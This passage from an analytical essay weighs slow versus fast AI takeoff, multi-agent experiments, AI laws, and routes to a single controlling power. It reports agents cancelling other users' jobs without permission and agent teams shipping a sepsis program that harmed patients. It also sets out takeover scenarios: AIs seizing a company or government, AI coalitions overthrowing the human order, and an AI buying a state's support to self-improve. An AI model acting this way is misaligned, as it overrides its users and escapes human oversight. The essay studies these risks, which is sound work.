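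People can fight over AI without any of them controlling the outcome. A backlash might slow AI in one country and drive its developers to another, leaving a result that neither side wanted. Jedlička himself expects trends to branch, reverse or jump, which makes the future less certain but doesn't put anyone in charge of it.

### One agent for everyone, or one each?

Nobody can test these arguments on a whole economy, but researchers can watch groups of AI agents share something scarce. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent serving all the users with a team in which each user had their own agent. They used five AI models and 77 scenarios, usually running each scenario 20 times. The users shared a computing budget, a deadline for software changes, the calendar of a fully booked clinic, or a group order or booking.

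The table shows results for two Claude models when the agents in a team could message each other. The clinic figures are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs. The other figures are percentages of the best achievable value.

| What the users shared | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
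|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software deadline | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honored it about twice as often as the teams did.

In teams of four that shared a computing budget, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted at some point, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. GPT and Qwen agents instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with this kind of interference usually produced more valuable work in total, but the users whose jobs were cut lost out.

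More communication didn't always help. The teams that shared a computing budget achieved almost nothing without messages, but the Opus 5 team at the clinic, where agents could read shared patient notes, did better without them.

Group orders often failed because an agent paid too early. Other agents had nearly always sent it the special request, but in a third to a half of the runs the message hadn't reached it before it paid. Paliskara and colleagues repeated the failed runs with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honored the request 73.1% of the time, compared with 45.5% when the runs were repeated without the rule.

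Rules worked even better at the clinic. The Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% after every agent received three instructions, such as to book the patient before ending the call. The single agent's rate was 84.3%. Under the software deadline, Opus 5 agents needed no leader once they knew which changes mattered most.

A group without a leader can therefore do well if somebody gives it good rules, which is encouraging for Hanson. But Paliskara and colleagues knew what a good outcome was and could repeat a scenario to see which rules worked, whereas the world economy will go through its transition only once.

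### When nobody checks the whole

The users in those scenarios wanted different things. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that a group can also go wrong when all its members share the same goals. The researchers asked either one agent or a team of nine (a manager and eight programmers) to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

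Srinivasan and colleagues tried this with five Claude models, typically about 30 times for each model and type of team. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points with the two weakest models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Evidently, a model's behavior alone or in one kind of team is a poor guide to its behavior in another kind.

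The teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished sepsis program, notice that it would harm patients, and try to fix it. These differences statistically explain 84% of the gap on this task, though much less on the news task. Each programmer was responsible for one part of the program and nobody for the whole, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one programmer responsible for safety, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. An economy has no manager who could appoint such a person. A government comes closest, but it has far less authority over companies than the manager had over eight programmers.

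### From teams to economies

These experiments show little about whole economies. The largest team had 52 agents, and a typical run covered a night of computing or a morning at a clinic. The scenarios had no courts, no market for scarce computing time and no reputations that lasted from one run to the next. Hanson relies on institutions of this kind, so the teams' failures are weak evidence against his view. The researchers also decided what counted as success, whereas people disagree about what a good economy would look like.

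The experiments are no closer to testing gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over many years. But they support one step of that argument, because agents that behave well alone can produce a bad result together. So a company that makes sure its AI is safe for each customer can't infer that millions of copies will be safe for society.

### What can laws reach?

In a slow takeoff, Alexander would put less effort into getting every technical detail of AI right in advance and more into influencing government and corporate policy. Laws are particularly useful when competition is the problem. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, but a law that binds both removes this disadvantage.

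Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Regulating these developers is a sensible way to intervene in a distributed process, because so few companies can afford to build such models. But the reporting rule covers only incidents, such as an AI escaping its developer's control and injuring someone, so it would not apply if a million companies each handed a few more decisions to AI every year.

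The European Union's AI Act covers more of the economy. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). The act also regulates sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, and requires that people be able to oversee those systems.

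Human oversight could slow the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because it keeps people involved where competition might push them out. But someone who approves a thousand AI decisions a day has little influence over any of them. The EU AI Act also applies only to AI that companies sell or use in the EU, and it doesn't determine who gets the income when AI replaces workers, which depends on taxes and on who owns the companies.

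Neither law requires developers to carry the insurance Hanson had in mind or provides for measuring how much influence people are losing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. Governments could start collecting such figures now, while they still depend on their citizens' work and taxes.

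## Could a shared, gradual process still end with one mind in charge?

Laws and institutions that suit an economy of many competing AIs might not preserve that competition. One AI could break away from the others late in a long boom. An AI that was far ahead could also lose its lead and become one competitor among many. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued in a long online chat about the likely order of events.

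### Christiano's test

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% today. He describes a fast takeoff as one in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of 30% growth in between.

Yudkowsky replied that he didn't expect 3,000% growth at any point. In the future he considers most likely, growth stays at about 5% until an AI suddenly kills everybody and remakes the world for its own purposes.

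The historical record mostly supports Christiano's view. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. The only apparent cases came before 3000 BC, when farming was spreading. But estimates of output that far back are mostly guesses about population.

### Why expect near-equals first?

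Christiano expects many AIs of similar ability before any decisive one, because a worse version of something is usually easier to build than a better one. He argues that if an AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, then years earlier somebody would have had an AI that could do it in a month, and that one would have taken off first.

Investors should have the same effect. Anyone who could raise the money to train an AI capable of conquering the world could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained a weaker AI that still transformed the world, and made enormous profits in those six months. Christiano expects trillions of dollars of investment by then, and he expects the leading projects to have already found the easy improvements.

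Yudkowsky answered that a precursor with 95% of the technology may have almost none of the impact. His example is chimpanzees, which share most of our brain design but have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. Christiano argues that chimpanzees fall short because evolution never selected them for doing science, whereas developers will try to make every AI as useful as they can. Yudkowsky thinks the example still shows that a small change in design can produce a huge range of abilities at once.

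He also returned to his reactor comparison. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction shrinks about 22,000-fold over 10,000 rounds. If each leads to 1.001, it grows by about the same factor. A tiny improvement in an AI could likewise turn a self-improvement loop that dies out into one that explodes.

But a nuclear chain reaction just above the threshold still needs almost 700 rounds to double. If each round of AI improvement takes months, rivals have time to cross the same threshold. Yudkowsky's comparison supports a sudden break only if the rounds are very short or the first project starts far above the threshold.

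They also disagreed about whether people would know where to invest. Yudkowsky borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something people could discover but few know. The Wright brothers built their airplane with a tiny fraction of what the world spent on transport. In the same way, somebody might spend $1 billion on the crucial approach to AI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it, even with trillions going into AI as a whole.

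### How their expectations look now

Christiano described a milestone on the way to takeoff, an AI that doubles the speed of AI research as a whole. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, which suggests that one company is near the milestone. No AI has taken over before this point, as Christiano expected, but the later doublings are the ones that would distinguish between the two views.

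His forecasts about particular companies did worse. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's coding model, might start at less than $10 million a year in revenue and then double annually. That would be at most about $320 million by 2026, but AI coding tools now earn billions.

He also predicted that competition would erode the high markup on Nvidia's chips. Yet Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in net income on $115.8 billion in quarterly revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Evidently, a leader can keep a valuable advantage for years despite having many rich rivals.

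Economic growth is still ordinary, which fits both views so far, but Yudkowsky expected it to stay ordinary. He thought regulation would keep AI from affecting output much, because researchers can already design a vaccine in a day but need years to get permission to sell it. He thought a company might have the technology for a true self-driving car and still be waiting for approval when the world ended. Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would block new factories, robots and solar panels.

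### The two sequences in growth rates

In the discussion of *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano proposed a simple model in which AIs can fully replace people and total output is human output plus AI output. The table adds the assumption that human output grows 3% a year. In every sequence except Yudkowsky's, year 5 is the first year in which total output doubles.

| Growth in total output | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
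|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI output triples every year | 6% | 10% | 23% | 52% | 100% |
| AI output grows fivefold every year | 3% | 4% | 8% | 28% | 100% |
| Yudkowsky's expectation | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | Sudden break |

If AI output triples every year, the economy more than doubles in the first four years, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. If AI output grows fivefold every year, the economy grows by only 50% in those four years, so the takeoff is fast. The dividing line is about 3.2-fold growth a year, so two very similar worlds could fall on opposite sides of it.

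Christiano once gave a fast takeoff a 30% chance by this test and later raised that to 40% or 50%. Most of that probability was on cases that only narrowly met the test, and he gave a truly sudden jump less than a 10% chance. He expects people and AIs to produce more together than separately, which would make growth more gradual than in the model.

He thinks a slow takeoff is very likely if AI revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars before AI transforms the world, but he is less sure if it only reaches hundreds of billions. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July, which is less than a thousandth of world output. If that revenue tripled every year, it would take more than six years to match the present world economy.

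Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that a year of 10% world growth caused by AI would be a sign that Christiano was right. How much warning that year would give depends on how fast AI output grows. If AI output triples each year, the year of 10% growth ends two years before the first one-year doubling of world output starts. If it grows fivefold each year, world growth stays below 10% until the year just before the doubling.

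Christiano's test concerns only speed. A world that had just been through a four-year doubling could still come under the control of one AI.

### A late breakthrough

Suppose the economy is already growing at 23% a year when one project discovers a much better AI design. The hardware the new AI needs would already have been built during the boom. Yudkowsky points out that a working artificial brain could become 100 times larger by running on 100 times as many processors. In a world full of data centers, this could happen much faster than in 2008.

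The boom would also have given everyone else powerful AIs to defend their computers and copy the discovery. So a late breakthrough would have to be larger than an early one to give its owner control, unless the others had failed to use their AIs.

Christiano accepts one version of this. He thinks a hard takeoff is very likely if people are unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day become willing. The narrower ban on self-improvement that Casar wants could create this situation. If chips and ordinary AI kept improving during the ban, the first company to break it, or to act after it ended, might progress very suddenly.

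### Conquest

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could become able to conquer the world even if takeoff resembled the Industrial Revolution but ran 10 to 100 times faster. He put the chance at 30% or more. He suggested that Germany in 1939 could probably have defeated the entire world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough in the industrial era, a lead of four months to three years might be enough in a takeoff, and technology projects often have leads of that length.

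Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in the argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. DSA, or decisive strategic advantage, means enough superiority to take over the world. A lead measured in time shrinks when everybody speeds up. For example, if rivals make 100 discoveries a year, a company with 100 secret discoveries is a year ahead. If rivals then work ten times as fast, the same secrets put the company only about five weeks ahead.

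If the leader relies mostly on discoveries everyone can use, it will struggle to keep a long lead. But Kokotajlo thinks a company that did about 30% of the strategically relevant research when a takeoff began would probably be able to gain a decisive advantage. Christiano agrees that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, though he doubts a company could.

A company might not need to fight a war to take power, because small groups often gain control of large ones. Kokotajlo imagines a company taking over the US government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, usually after its own AIs have taken control of it. This would be hard to see in measures of economic concentration, because many firms could still be competing when one of them gained control of the state.

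### Merger

Several AIs could also take control together, without one defeating the others. In the discussion of his review, Kokotajlo describes powerful AIs with different origins forming a coalition to overthrow the human order, as in a political revolution. They would need to trust each other enough to divide the gains. Copies of the same model might find this easier than AIs with different goals, so an economy with many companies may be more exposed to this risk if those companies rely on only a few models.

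If rival developers swapped shares, as Hanson proposes, they could end up merging peacefully. If every developer owned equal parts of all the others, none would gain much by winning the race, and they would have good reason to act as one company. This would make a dangerous race less likely, but it would also remove some of the competition that keeps any one group from deciding the outcome.

### Bostrom's singleton hypothesis

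All these routes could end in what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world with one decision-making agency at the top. In a September 1998 post to the Extropians list, Bostrom wrote that a singleton faces no outside competition but could still allow fierce competition within it.

That November Bostrom explained that a singleton could contain many independent minds. He thought global efficiency mattered more, by which he meant avoiding collective waste such as a destructive race to colonize space. A singleton could have any goal, including letting people and their successors live as they like without coercion. Peter McCluskey, another member of the list, suggested the term "noncoercive world government" for this.

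In his later essay, Bostrom proposed the singleton hypothesis, that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thought it more likely true than not, partly because people have organized themselves into ever larger units, from bands of hunters to states and international institutions. Better surveillance and lie detection could extend this trend, but cryptography could make central control harder.

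The trend is less steady than this suggests. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, mainly because empires broke up. International institutions have also grown, but few can force a powerful state to do anything.

Bostrom's main argument for a good singleton is that it could solve problems that independent powers can't. It could end arms races, which are costly even without a war, and prevent one group from using a technological lead to take most of the world's resources. It could also stop competition from gradually producing beings or societies that nobody would want. Kulveit and colleagues' account of how people could lose influence is a more detailed version of this last worry.

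The main danger is that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilization. When one country adopts a disastrous policy today, its people can leave, other countries can show them a better way, and rivals may eventually overtake it. A bad singleton would have no other countries around it, and with good enough surveillance and control over people's minds, it might last forever. An attempt to create one by force could also start a terrible war.

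A singleton could preserve some of these protections by allowing different societies within it, as Bostrom suggests. But it could also stop allowing them, whereas a country can't abolish its independent neighbors at will. A singleton formed before anyone has tested its institutions is therefore a much greater gamble than one that gives up some control in return for ways to correct its mistakes.

### Who would write the treaty?

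Bostrom thought a catastrophe could speed up the growth of public support for a singleton. The League of Nations and the United Nations were both founded after world wars. If a singleton began this way, governments would negotiate its powers, their publics could object, and the rules would be set before anyone had to obey them. If it began with a self-improving AI instead, the AI's maker would have to get its goals right with far fewer people involved.

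Kokotajlo has since written *AI 2040*, a policy roadmap, with many co-authors. According to Lawfare, the roadmap has the United States and China agree to make their AI research highly transparent so that neither feels forced to race, which would delay superintelligence.

That would not be a singleton, since either country could leave. It might become one if the two built an inspection body that could stop secret projects anywhere, including their own. People who want only a delay would then have to decide how much permanent power to give the body that enforces it.

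### When a single leader becomes one of many

A local takeoff could also turn into a shared one. The leader might run out of easy improvements and wait months for new chips while its rivals caught up. It might sell its AI to raise money, and some customers would copy it. Its methods might also leak. Britain tried to keep its early industrial machinery secret, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the designs out. Secrecy can still delay rivals long enough to matter. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, yet it tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

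In *Semihard Takeoff* (2014), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes an AI that uses society to get ahead. He thinks a five-minute takeoff is unlikely, partly because somebody would probably notice a program ordering lots of hardware. He imagines an AI taking about five years to go from a toddler's level to an adult's, and five more to become superhuman.

In Goertzel's example, an AI makes a fortune on the financial markets and buys the support of Azerbaijan's leaders. The country gets rich, arms itself and threatens nobody, so he doubts that the United States would risk a nuclear war to stop it. The AI then improves itself safely there. It might not need such a plan, since companies and governments would be eager to use a capable AI.

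People have adopted AI eagerly, but several companies' AIs have spread at once, and the companies collect the income. A human-level trading AI would now face other AIs in every market, which would make it harder to earn a fortune. The stronghold might also be attacked early on, just as Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 because it feared what Iraq might later do with it.

Goertzel worries most about the years when the AI still needs people. It would have to bargain with them, and some people want things that are terrible for others. He considers it wild speculation that an advanced AI would exterminate humanity. But in his own scenario, an AI with bad goals would have several years to acquire money, allies and weapons, so both the AI and its human partners could be dangerous.

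Goertzel still expected a quick final stage in later remarks that Afifi-Sabet quotes in *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*. He said a human-level AI could lead to a radically superhuman one within a few years, unless it slowed its own development out of caution. An AI might have reason to be cautious if it didn't know how to give a smarter successor the same goals.

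### Which early choices would last?

According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky thought in 1998 that the world after the Singularity could take care of itself. Bostrom replied that several futures might be possible, and that human choices before the final moments could decide between them. Which choices are most likely to last depends on the route to the Singularity.

| Route | What would probably last | What would probably fade |
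|---|---|---|
| Late breakthrough | The new AI's goals | The plans of companies that led the earlier boom |
| Conquest or capture | The winner's early advantages in chips, research or political access | The losers' institutions |
| Merger | Each party's bargaining power when it joined | Goals that few of the parties shared |
| Agreement | Rules on membership, voting and inspection | Some of the technical leader's advantage |
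| A local lead that leaks or spreads by trade | The first AI's design and some of its habits | Its makers' control |

Agreements can preserve their starting conditions for a long time. The five permanent seats on the UN Security Council still belong to the main victors of 1945, although the balance of power has changed greatly. If a treaty on superintelligence gave vetoes to the countries that led in AI when they signed it, those countries might keep them long after losing their lead.

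Thieves who leaked a model's weights would spread its habits along with its abilities, and those who used the copies might not know how to change the habits. Companies that trained new models on its answers could pass some of those habits on too. The original makers might then have more influence on how AIs behave than on who owns them, and a flaw they had missed could spread to competitors worldwide.
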